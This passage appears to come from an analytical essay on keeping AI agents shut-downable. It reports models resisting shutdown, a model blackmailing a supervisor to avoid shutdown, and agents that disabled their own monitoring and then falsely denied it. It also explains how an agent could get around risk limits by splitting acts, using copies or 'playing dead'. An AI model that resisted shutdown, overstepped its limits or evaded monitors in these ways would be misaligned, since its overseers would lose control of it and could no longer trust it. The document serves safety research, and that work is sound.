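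Now suppose two skiers each threaten a different group of ten, and each has a chance of innocence just below the threshold. The theory permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so the theory seems to prohibit shooting both.

Huemer's more general objection is that thresholds violate the principle that if it is right to do *A* whether or not you do *B*, and right to do *B* whether or not you do *A*, then it is right to do both. For example, a court may convict one defendant whose guilt is almost certain, but a system that convicts thousands of such defendants will almost certainly punish some innocent people. If knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong, it seems wrong to run such a system.

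Absolute duties to act have the opposite problem. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor has $20,000 and believes that helping to create a masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift considered alone is a mistake, because the money should go to the poor, but the combined chance of a masterpiece passes the threshold, so the donor should make both gifts. A duty to report faults could have the same problem if two minor faults each fell just short of mattering to the supervisor's decision.

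The shutdown version of the skiers is less paradoxical. Suppose the billing agent receives two unsigned requests to stop, and each has a 4% chance of coming from the supervisor. With a confidence limit of 5%, the agent may ignore either request on its own. But the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%, so it must not ignore both. It can comply with both by stopping once, which seems reasonable. However, a stranger could stop the agent by sending enough implausible requests. If each has a 0.1% chance of being genuine and the agent treats them as independent, 52 requests are enough.

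Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds by arguing that deontological constraints protect individuals. On their view, whether it is permissible to shoot a skier depends on the chance that he is innocent, which the presence of another skier doesn't change. Both shots can therefore be permissible, even though together they carry a higher risk of shooting an innocent person than either does alone.

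Whether this helps an AI designer depends on who bears the risk. If a developer sells the billing agent to 1,000 firms, each supervisor faces only the risk from her own agent, so it makes some sense to consider each risk separately. But if one agent performs 1,000 acts in the same firm, they all threaten the same supervisor's control, and she can object to their combined risk.

Another response is to apply the prohibition only to what someone aims at. An agent might be certain that it isn't trying to influence the button, even if it is uncertain whether its actions will do so. Huemer reports Smith and Jackson's doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions, and suggests that a rule covering only conscious intentions might avoid this problem. The more serious objection is that someone can intentionally harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Similarly, an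 agent can deliberately ignore a stop request without knowing whether it came from its overseer.

### Ignoring risks that are small enough

Treating a violation as infinitely bad cannot replace a probability threshold, because any positive chance of an infinite loss has an infinitely bad expected value. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows the problem with the example of a doctor who can treat a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, 1% and 0.000001% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the last, but if the patient's death counts as an infinite loss, the calculation ranks the three drugs equally. An agent that used this method would rate sending an email as no better than cutting its cable if the email had any chance of interfering with shutdown.

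Smith builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, which measures different kinds of value separately and lets people ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith judges which risks are small enough by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. It would be abnormal for the shutdown signal to fail because a new wire broke, since something must have gone wrong. Suppose instead that the agent sends the signal through a server that randomly drops one message in a million. A dropped message is very improbable, but it is part of how the server normally works, so the agent could not ignore that risk.

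On this measure, the risk that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the largest of the separate risks. Two negligible risks therefore can't add up to a serious one, which removes the skier paradox. But for a shutdown button, the accumulation is a real danger. If 1,000 independent faults each have a 0.1% chance of disabling the button, at least one of them probably will, even if each fault would be highly abnormal. The supervisor therefore also needs a limit on the total probability.

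### Splitting one act into many

An agent can also split a large influence into small ones that each stay within the limit. Suppose the shift limit is 1 point and deleting the billing error from the report would lower the press probability by 15 points. The agent could instead make fifteen edits that each lower it by 1 point. It might call the error a discrepancy, move it to the second page, shorten the description, and so on until the last edit removes the line. If the rule compares each edit with the report just before it, every edit is permitted, even though together they have the same effect as deleting the error in one step.

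Designers could compare every edit with the original report, so that the second edit would count as 2 points and break the limit. The agent could then edit the template for future reports once each evening, so that the original changes too. An agent that gains by staying on and searches for the best permitted sequence of actions will tend to find such sequences, even without a plan to evade the rule.

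An agent can evade a confidence limit in the same way. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an agent that divides one act certain to kill someone into *n* acts, each with a 1/*n* chance of killing. With 100 acts, each has a 1% risk. A rule that prohibits the single act should also prohibit the whole series.

The underlying problem is that "one act" has no fixed definition. Writing a report could count as one act, as forty (one per sentence) or as several thousand (one per keystroke). The smaller each act is, the more influence a per-act limit allows in total.

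### Budgets for lifetimes, policies and copies

One solution is to give the agent a lifetime risk budget, such as keeping its total chance of ever interfering below 5%. Splitting an act into smaller ones then gains nothing, because their risks all count against the same budget. But an agent whose ordinary acts each have a 0.1% risk can perform only 51 of them, so at 50 acts a day it runs out on the second day. To last a year of 250 working days, it would have to keep the average risk below about 0.0004% per act, and nobody can estimate risks that small for an act like sending an email.

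Once the agent has used up its budget, every option may be forbidden, including silence. Designers could have it shut itself down, but this would be dangerous for an agent running an electricity grid, and the overseer would no longer decide when the shutdown happens. They could instead have it ask her to review its record and renew the budget. The risk would keep accumulating, reaching 64% after twenty budgets of 5%, but she would know about it and could stop the agent.

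A budget also doesn't determine how the agent uses it. An agent that gains by staying on could take extreme care to keep its emails from influencing shutdown decisions, then use the rest of the budget on an action with a 5% chance of disabling the button.

Designers could apply the limit to the agent's whole policy before it starts work. This also prevents splitting, but it allows the agent to concentrate its interference in rare situations. Suppose the agent cuts the cable to its supervisor's button only if it makes a mistake serious enough to get it replaced. If the probability of such a mistake is 4%, the policy satisfies a 5% limit, even though the button never works when the supervisor needs it to replace the agent.

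The limit could apply again at every point in the agent's life, taking account of what has happened so far. This rules out cutting the cable after a serious mistake, because the chance of interference would by then be 100%. But the agent gets a new allowance whenever an earlier risk doesn't lead to interference, so the risks can add up. An agent that takes a 5% risk each month has a 64% chance of interfering within twenty months.

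Copies of an agent create the same problem as repeated acts. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% lifetime chance of interfering, the chance that at least one interferes is again 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, each copy would have to stay below about 0.005%. If every new copy came with its own budget, an agent could also get around the limit by creating copies that each take a small part of the risk.

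A shared budget closes this loophole, but one careless copy could use it up and leave all the others unable to work. The copies would also need to report how much of the budget they had used. It would be safer to keep the record of use outside the agents, where they cannot alter it, and to have people use audits to estimate the risks instead of relying on the agents' own figures. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the calculation for independent risks may misrepresent what one flaw could do.

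Totals of accumulated risk are useful as alarms. If the total estimated from the firm's log reaches 5%, somebody should look at what the agent has been doing, even if each act was within its limit. No version of the total works well as permission to interfere up to some amount.

### Barrington's model of absolute constraints

Barrington gives a formal model of how an AI could follow absolute constraints when it is uncertain. Part of the argument for such constraints is that an AI's wish to do something terrible is evidence that it is misaligned. For example, an AI that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to be misaligned than right. The same could be true of an agent that concludes it should deceive its overseer for her own good.

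Each outcome in the model has two scores. Its deontic weight measures how well the agent upholds its duties, and its value measures everything else. The agent chooses an act in three steps:

1. It calculates the average deontic weight of each act.
2. It rounds these averages to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, and keeps only the acts with the highest result.
3. It chooses the act with the highest average value among those that remain.

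Suppose *n* = 0.1 and disabling one agent's shutdown button for an evening has a weight of −1. Averages between −0.05 and 0 then round to zero.

| Act | Chance of a violation | Weight of the violation | Average weight | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one computer | 3% | −1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Restart the office network | 7% | −1 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| Update the software on every copy | 3% | −10 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

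The agent may restart the computer if doing so is useful enough. It may not take either of the other two actions, whatever the benefits, as long as it has an alternative whose risk rounds to zero. The software update is no more likely to cause a violation than restarting one computer, but the violation would be ten times as serious. An ordinary confidence limit would treat these two actions alike because it depends only on the probability of a violation.

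The model also avoids D'Alessandro's objection that a probability threshold gives an AI no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden acts. If every available act rounds to below zero, Barrington's agent chooses among those whose rounded weight is closest to zero. Rounding keeps small differences in risk from dominating the decision. Acts with average weights of −0.42 and −0.44 both round to −0.4, so the agent chooses between them by value. On some rival views, an agent must always take the smaller of two serious risks, even if the difference is slight and the other act is far more valuable.

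Barrington proposes giving the agent two shutdown duties. It must not interfere with the button, and it must comply when someone presses it. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses the button, so designers don't need to make shutting down exactly as attractive as carrying on, as indifference methods try to do. But an agent that wants to stay on will look for loopholes, so designers have to state the duties precisely and train the agent to follow them.

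Splitting a large risk into small ones is one such loophole, because each small risk rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, so that it can take less risk afterward. This amounts to a lifetime risk budget, and every useful act may eventually count as a violation.

The rounding also has an odd result, which Barrington illustrates with an example. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nothing happens if he doesn't. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but a 1% risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to save the others, even though this saves them only if it kills Amber.

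If Ronnie knew that pulling the trigger would kill Amber, his duty would forbid it. If he knew that it wouldn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he shouldn't pull it if he knows the outcome, whichever it is, but he should pull it if he doesn't know. Barrington argues that this is not irrational for someone who judges acts by duties as well as outcomes.

It is still a worrying trait in an agent, because Ronnie gets a better expected result by not checking the chamber. Suppose the billing agent thinks there is a 4% chance that a useful sentence would mislead its supervisor. It may send the sentence now, but would have to leave it out if a check showed it was misleading, so the agent has a reason not to check. Designers would need to make the usual checks a duty too.

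Barrington suggests two ways to train an agent of this kind. One is to punish it for the risks it takes, even when things turn out well. For example, a medical AI would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the drug cured the headache. The other is to train two systems, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. Because the maximiser learns to propose acts that the vetoer will accept, it may learn to propose a series of acts that are each just safe enough, so the vetoer would have to keep track of earlier proposals.

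### A bound for objectives learned with error

Barrington's agent needs to know its duties and estimate risks correctly. Nayebi asks how often an agent would break its rules if it had learned them with some error. As before, the agent's five ranked objectives have weights α₁ to α₅, and *B* caps the value of any task. The agent fails if it acts or switches itself off without waiting for the human, lies, or has an avoidable impact on the world.

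Let *e* be the most by which the learned score can differ from the true one in any situation, and let *q* be how far the agent's plan falls short of the best possible plan. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ (*q* + 4*e*)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅,

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅,

Δ₃ = *c*α₄ − 2*B*α₅,

and *c* is the smallest impact, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent's objective can register.

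These Δs are safety margins for waiting, telling the truth and avoiding impact. If the agent lied with probability *P*, it could raise its true score by at least *P*Δ₂ by telling the truth. A nearly optimal plan leaves little room for improvement, so *P* must be small. For example, if the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and *B* and *c* are both 1, the margins are 4, 4 and 2. The sum in the second bracket is then 1, and errors of *q* = *e* = 0.002 limit the chance of failure to 1%.

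The assumption about *e* is demanding because it limits the error in every possible situation, whereas ordinary training and testing give evidence about average error in situations like those in the data. A learned objective could be accurate on nearly all reports but badly wrong about an unusual one, and a capable planner may seek out such cases.

Very small impacts are also a problem. If the agent can register a 0.1-percentage-point change in the press probability, *c* could be 0.001, and α₄ would have to be more than 2,000 times *B*α₅. A February 2026 version of Nayebi's paper suggests avoiding this by either ignoring any impact below a fixed margin or rounding every impact up to the next multiple of some step size.

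The two remedies have opposite effects on splitting. Suppose the change in press probability is the only impact the agent measures. With a margin of 1 point, fifteen edits that each lower the probability by 1 point incur no penalty. With rounding up to steps of 5 points, each edit incurs the penalty for a 5-point change, so the fifteen edits together incur five times the penalty of a single deletion. But the agent also incurs the 5-point penalty for an email that changes the probability by 0.01 points, so the rule again permits almost nothing.

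Nayebi extends the result to agents that make *T* decisions and value each later round γ times as much as the one before. The bound now includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

It grows because a failure in the distant future hardly affects the agent's score today, so even a nearly optimal plan may contain one.

The proof also requires each margin to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅. This requirement allows for the effect of one decision on later rewards. Nayebi notes that if γ is at least ½, designers cannot meet it by raising α₁ alone, and proposes limiting the rewards to tighten the calculation.

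The margin for low impact is even more restrictive. It is smaller than α₄, while *M* is more than four times α₄, so the stated condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Each extra round then makes the bound more than nine times larger. If the bound starts at 1%, it exceeds 100% by the fourth round, so it gives no protection over a long series of decisions. An actual agent might do much better than the theorem guarantees.

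Nayebi also proves a separate bound on the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). If none of the failures occurs, the chance that the loss exceeds a level λ at any point in *T* rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2*T*)). Since λ cannot be more than 1, the bound for 100 rounds is always at least 99.5%, so it shows little more than that loss of control is not certain.

The extension covers agents that create other agents, assuming each new agent inherits the same objectives. Inheritance keeps the priorities in the right order, but the agents' risks still add up, as copies' risks do.

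### When the environment changes slightly

A firm may test an agent in one setting and then use it in another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that shuts down in the first setting will also do so in a slightly different one. The paper represents a setting as a finite set of states, with each action determining the probabilities of moving between them. Some states count as safely shut down, and the agent can never leave them.

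The first result concerns agents that come close to the highest possible score. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best score reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best score reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. Two settings are similar if their states give similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves similar.

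The result also requires that no other state in the new setting be too much like shutdown. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change can produce what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". In their example, the agent can enter a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but has a tiny chance of letting it out again. All nearly optimal policies use this state and never shut down. For the billing agent, this state might be a sleep mode that the supervisor cannot distinguish from being off.

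The second result concerns a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and limits how quickly its chance of eventually shutting down can fall. For small enough changes, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states).

Here λ depends on how long the agent tends to run before it shuts down. If it has one working state and a 90% chance of staying in it at each step, λ is 0.9.

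Suppose there is one shutdown state, and a small change gives the agent a 0.01% chance of escaping at each step and lowers its chance of stopping by the same amount. The size of this change is 0.0002, because two probabilities each move by 0.0001.

| Original chance of stopping at each step | Multiplier | Fall allowed by the bound | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
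| 1% | 10,100 | 202 points, which is no limit | 1 point |

The longer-running agent has more opportunities to escape, so the same small change does ten times as much damage. The bound is much looser than the actual fall in both cases, and for the longer-running agent it provides no guarantee.

This result assumes that the policy stays the same and that its output changes smoothly with its input. Language models meet the second condition, but their output may be so sensitive to their input that the bound allows only tiny changes. Gunter and colleagues also warn that a more capable model will be better at telling a test from real use. Its internal representations of the two will then be further apart, which weakens the guarantee. Researchers can measure this distance, however.

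Both results are about whether the agent eventually stops, not whether it stops when asked. An agent could resist its overseer for a year and still count as safe if it shut down afterwards. Gunter and colleagues point out that giving any agent a tiny chance of stopping at every step would make it safe by their definition. They suggest extending the work to Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability.

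The second bound also applies only near the setting where the firm calculated it. A firm that adjusts its billing system every week could find each adjustment acceptable and still end the year with an agent that rarely stops. To catch this, the firm would have to compare the current system with the one it originally tested, as well as with last week's.

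## Whether interference can be taught and stated in words

Most current AI agents run on language models. Developers train these models on examples and give them written instructions, hoping they learn the right idea, rather than programming in a condition such as P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. Thornley doubts this can produce a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting is too complicated. Thorstad thinks models generalise well from their training, and that a clear request with good reasons changes what an agent should believe and prefer.

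### The argument from complexity

Developers could try to train an agent always to do what people want. They could also aim for a narrower trait that Thornley calls Reliable Aversion, which is a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley considers both worth attempting but gives four ways in which the training could fail:

1. The developers may reward the wrong behaviour.
2. The agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards.
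3. The developers can't check which lesson it has learned.
4. The agent may start working against them partway through training.

Complexity makes each failure more likely, and the narrower trait is more complex than it looks. Manipulating a user counts as resisting shutdown but satisfying a user does not, and a trainer needs to know a lot about what people want to tell the two apart. Thornley contrasts this with the simple condition that an agent that reliably chooses *X* over *Y* and *Y* over *Z* also reliably chooses *X* over *Z*. Anyone can check whether a set of choices meets this condition without knowing what people want.

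Suppose the billing agent's developers punish it for cutting the cable and for deleting the error, and reward it for explaining the error honestly and for fixing it. All three lessons below fit those four examples but differ on the other two acts, so the agent could learn the wrong one.

| Lesson the agent might learn | Silence about the second fault | Routine query |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage equipment or delete records | Permitted | Permitted |
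| Do not damage equipment or hide faults | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do not damage equipment, hide faults or distract her from the report | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the developers added examples of silence and distraction, they would then need examples of mail filters that hide alerts, alarms with flat batteries and staff calendars that put a lenient deputy in charge. These have little in common except their effect on the supervisor's control, and the agent can handle cases nobody thought of only if it learns to recognise that effect.

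The aversion also has to be strong enough, because if it works like a fixed penalty, it will fail once the agent has enough to gain. A tester who sees the agent refuse to delete an error for a gain of 15 doesn't know whether it would refuse for 150. This is why Thornley prefers to train POST, which trainers can define without describing what people want.

The argument is weaker against obedience, since an agent needs to know little about human preferences to stop when told. It applies mainly to the link between the agent's acts and the overseer's decision. Even there, the difficulty of learning an idea depends on what the learner already knows. Defining "cover-up" from first principles would take pages, but someone who understands lying and blame can grasp the word from one example. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of cover-ups.

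### Whether models generalise the idea

In his case for generalisation, Thorstad is replying to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their model assumes that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met and leaves its behaviour in all others open. The agent is then equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that do best in training.

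Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any reward function under which shutting down is best, there is another with the rewards for shutdown and the other state swapped. Training gives no reason to favour either function, and a sufficiently patient agent with the swapped rewards will not shut down. If there are nine such alternative states, and each is as likely as shutdown to have the highest reward, a very patient agent chooses shutdown 10% of the time.

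Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, despite the many other things they could do with it, because they have learned what theft is. Thorstad argues that current models likewise learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and respond to those features in new settings. An agent that has met similar situations may therefore work out that it should honour a shutdown request in a new one. Thorstad accepts that models don't generalise perfectly, and that training with more shutdown requests might make them safer.

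This is a good objection to the theorem, but theft is an easier concept than interference. People have described and judged a great many thefts and agree about most of them. They have judged far fewer cases of an agent influencing the decision to shut it down, and may well disagree about some, such as the routine query. A model that generalised perfectly from human judgements would inherit any such disagreement.

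A model can also understand what interference is and still interfere, just as thieves usually know what theft is. So Thornley's worry about the strength of an aversion would remain even if every model could classify the billing agent's acts correctly.

### What a request changes

Thorstad's other argument is that an agent that would rather carry on might still prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. For example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers eating it to leaving it, but when its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does so. Thornley's First Theorem describes the first kind of preference.

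A request could have this effect as evidence that carrying on would end badly, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people make such requests when nothing is wrong. Take the earlier case, where shutdown is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10, or −1,000 in a catastrophe that the agent at first thinks 0.1% likely. Suppose its overseer would certainly press the button before a catastrophe, but also presses it on 20% of ordinary evenings. A press then raises the agent's estimate only to

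0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.5%.

Continuing is still worth about 5 on average, so an agent guided only by this evidence would prefer to continue. If the overseer adds a reason that she would give on one ordinary evening in 1,000, the estimate rises to about 50% and the agent prefers to stop. Reasons can therefore make a large difference, as Thorstad expects. But obedience requires the agent to stop even when the overseer gives no reason, and she may not give one if she is in a hurry.

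A request can also directly affect what the agent prefers. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, provided everything else turns out the same. An agent that respects human wishes would violate this assumption after a request, because it would prefer having complied to having resisted. Thornley argues that developers would find it hard to train a specific aversion to manipulating buttons. Thorstad replies that they need to do so only if the agent would otherwise tend to ignore such requests, and that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

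That reply suits the catastrophic cases Thorstad discusses. It helps less with the billing agent, whose supervisor may want to stop it over a minor error and has no emphatic warning to give. The agent also deletes the error before anyone has asked it to stop, and the deletion may be the reason nobody does. An argument about how agents respond to requests to stop doesn't show that they will let people make those requests.

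### Experiments with clearer instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the tests in which requesting the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

The researchers then varied the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. When they added that this instruction took priority over all others, the rate fell to 2%.

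The drop from 67% to 2% suggests that Grok 4 mostly understood what people were asking and gave it lower priority than the maths problems. As noted earlier, most models resisted more when the same instruction was moved to the system prompt. This supports the same reading, since a model that lacked the concept should have resisted equally often in both places.

Understanding how to comply also seems to matter. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explained to three models how to comply, the resistance disappeared, even though the explanation gave shutdown no higher priority than before. The resistance therefore probably came from uncertainty about what the models were supposed to do.

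Thorstad concludes that these experiments are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons are clear. They cover a single task in which nobody would have been harmed, and most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from one model. But the researchers wrote the clarifications after seeing the models fail. An overseer can't write one for a failure she hasn't seen, and if an agent needs a separate explanation for each new kind of shutdown, it hasn't learned the general idea.

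### What the models said when they carried on

The October 2026 ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues cover many more situations. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and inserted six differently worded requests at ten points in each. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the sender's signature.

The wording of the message affected how often models complied. One message told the model that the requesting team had cancelled its task and added, "Your changes will not be merged." It did not explicitly order the model to stop, yet it produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections. In the sessions with real developers, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. Models seem to stop more readily when the task no longer matters, as one would expect if pursuing the task competes with following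 the request.

Another message warned the model that it had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it could process) and ordered it to stop. This message produced the highest rate on the programming tasks, 1.5%. A model called Kimi K3 treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reasons non-compliant models gave. The table groups these labels by the kind of failure they suggest.

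| Stated reason | Programming tasks | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted that the request was genuine | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Put the task first, or was nearly finished | 26.4% | 27.4% | 33.8% |
| Took the request as a deadline, or agreed to stop but chose "postpone" | 6.0% | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Gave no reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

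Models ranked the task above the request in roughly a quarter to a third of the failures in each collection. They rarely misread the request or the available options, except in the developer sessions, where many accepted that they should stop and then picked the wrong action. On the programming tasks, models gave no explanation in over half the failures, so the table can't show which problem is more common there.

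Signature checks give somewhat better evidence because they remove one source of doubt. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25.1% on the programming tasks and 11.4% on the command-line tasks. Many of the models that called a request suspicious on the command-line tasks had not used the check. They may not have understood how to resolve their doubt, or the doubt may have been a convenient reason to continue.

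Non-compliance also depended on when the request arrived. On the programming tasks, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, when more models claimed to be almost finished. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it questioned fewer of the later requests. A developer who saw only the two overall rates would miss that the models were failing for different reasons.

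Passing such a test may not mean much if the model knows it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the chance that each record came from a test. Inserting the request raised the average estimate for the developer sessions from 43% to 79%. The benchmark tasks scored above 90% with or without it. The estimates ran high overall, and even records of real use in a separate collection averaged 81%. With a cutoff of 95%, however, the two models correctly sorted about nine in ten records in that collection, which also included tests. The developer sessions therefore still resembled real use after the request was inserted, while the benchmark tasks looked more like tests. This makes good behaviour on the benchmark tasks weaker evidence of what a model would do in real use.

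### The missing tests of influence

These experiments mainly test tampering and obedience. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, but this would again test tampering unless the environment also included a person whose decision to shut the agent down depended on what it told her.

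Thorstad describes one experiment that does involve the shutdown decision. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It had very probably learned from all the human writing it had read that blackmail interferes with a decision, so this looks more like a failure of motive than of understanding.

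But blackmail is easy to classify and works through fear, so testing for it doesn't show whether a model would recognise a selective report as interference, or avoid writing one. The persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues did not involve shutdown decisions. These experiments therefore test the distinction between manipulating a user and satisfying one, on which Thornley's argument rests, less than any other part of the concept.

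### The wording in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers already try to put the constraint into words. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave, and revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

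OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle on supporting oversight and correction, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026). The August version already prohibited models from aiming to escape shutdown, and the revision also covers what they do. Models must now cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them. They must not conceal or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, whether directly or indirectly.

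| Duty in the Model Spec | Closest formal idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause when an authorised person says so | Obedience | The model has to recognise who is authorised |
| Do not obstruct correction or evade monitoring | A ban on tampering | It also protects human control over future models |
| Do not conceal or falsify relevant information | A ban on misleading the overseer | The model has to judge what is relevant |
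| Raise signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour through proper channels | Vigilance | The model need not ensure that anyone acts on the warning |

These duties don't require the chance of shutdown to stay constant, so the billing agent could fix its error. Deleting the error would conceal relevant information, as would staying silent about the second fault if it matters to the supervisor's decision. The wording handles these cases better than Nayebi's truth term, which an agent can satisfy by saying nothing. It does so by relying on the word "relevant", so the model must judge for itself what the informed-overseer baseline tries to define precisely.

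The new principle has "root" status, so no developer or user instruction can override it. In this respect it resembles an absolute constraint. But the status determines which instruction should take precedence when instructions conflict, and a model may still fail to apply the principle. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Root status also leaves open what a model should do when two root principles conflict. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes inaction the default in such cases. For a billing agent that has to choose between protecting private data and reporting a fault, inaction could mean silence. That version also let a model set aside an instruction it suspected was mistaken. This is sensible for a typing error but risky for a shutdown request, because an agent pursuing a task can easily suspect a mistake. The October principle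 reduces this risk by stating that a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model feels certain, and that this judgement does not take precedence over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) points to another useful passage in the spec. A model may consider what a user would want after more thought, and may raise it with the user, but must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. This rules out the behavior of an agent with the hypothetical button, which would ignore an actual press if the supervisor would have decided otherwise after ordinary conduct.

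Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but criticises many of the Spec's new examples because, in each one, several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. The billing agent's developers would have the same problem if every example of interference they used was also a lie, a breach of security and bad for the customer. The agent could learn to avoid any of those three things without learning to protect the supervisor's decision.

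### Instructions read as permission

A written rule can also fail because a model misjudges when an exception applies. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

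On the most charitable reading, the agents knew that they should not weaken monitoring without permission but were wrong about what gives permission. Almost any useful rule about oversight leaves room for this mistake, because engineers sometimes need to let an agent repair or replace a monitoring tool. An agent that takes an instruction to "clear whatever is slowing the job down" literally could think it covers a monitor. Thorstad's confidence in generalisation is less reassuring here, because a model can understand monitoring, permission and instructions well and still misjudge whether a particular instruction permits a change to monitoring.

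A designer could require permission that names the monitor and comes from someone with authority over it. The revised Spec has a similar requirement for some side effects. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission before it imposes a large burden on the user that the request doesn't imply, or affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. But OpenAI moved that principle from root to user level in the same revision, so a user can waive it, while the ban on evading monitoring remains at root level.

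Misreading an instruction doesn't readily explain the false denial, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had no obvious reason to hide what it had done. The agent may have misreported its own work by mistake, as language models sometimes do, or it may have known that its operator would object. These two explanations call for different remedies, and the incident alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

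### Separating a missing concept from a missing motive

An experiment could test separately whether a model recognizes interference and whether the same model commits it. Researchers would first collect cases where people largely agree on the answer, such as deleting a serious fault from a report, which is interference, or truthfully explaining that an error is harmless, which is not. They would ask the model to classify these acts when another agent performs them. In separate sessions, the model would write the report, and a person who had seen only that report would decide whether to stop the model.

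The researchers would then vary what the model could gain by carrying on. In some sessions its task would already be complete, while in others a shutdown would leave valuable work unfinished. They would also vary the instructions, adding either an explanation of what counts as misleading the overseer or a statement that informing her takes priority over the task. The invented figures below show how often two models might write misleading reports.

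| | Nothing to gain | Unfinished task | Unfinished task, concept explained | Unfinished task, priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that lacks the concept | 30% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Model that lacks the motive | 5% | 30% | 30% | 5% |

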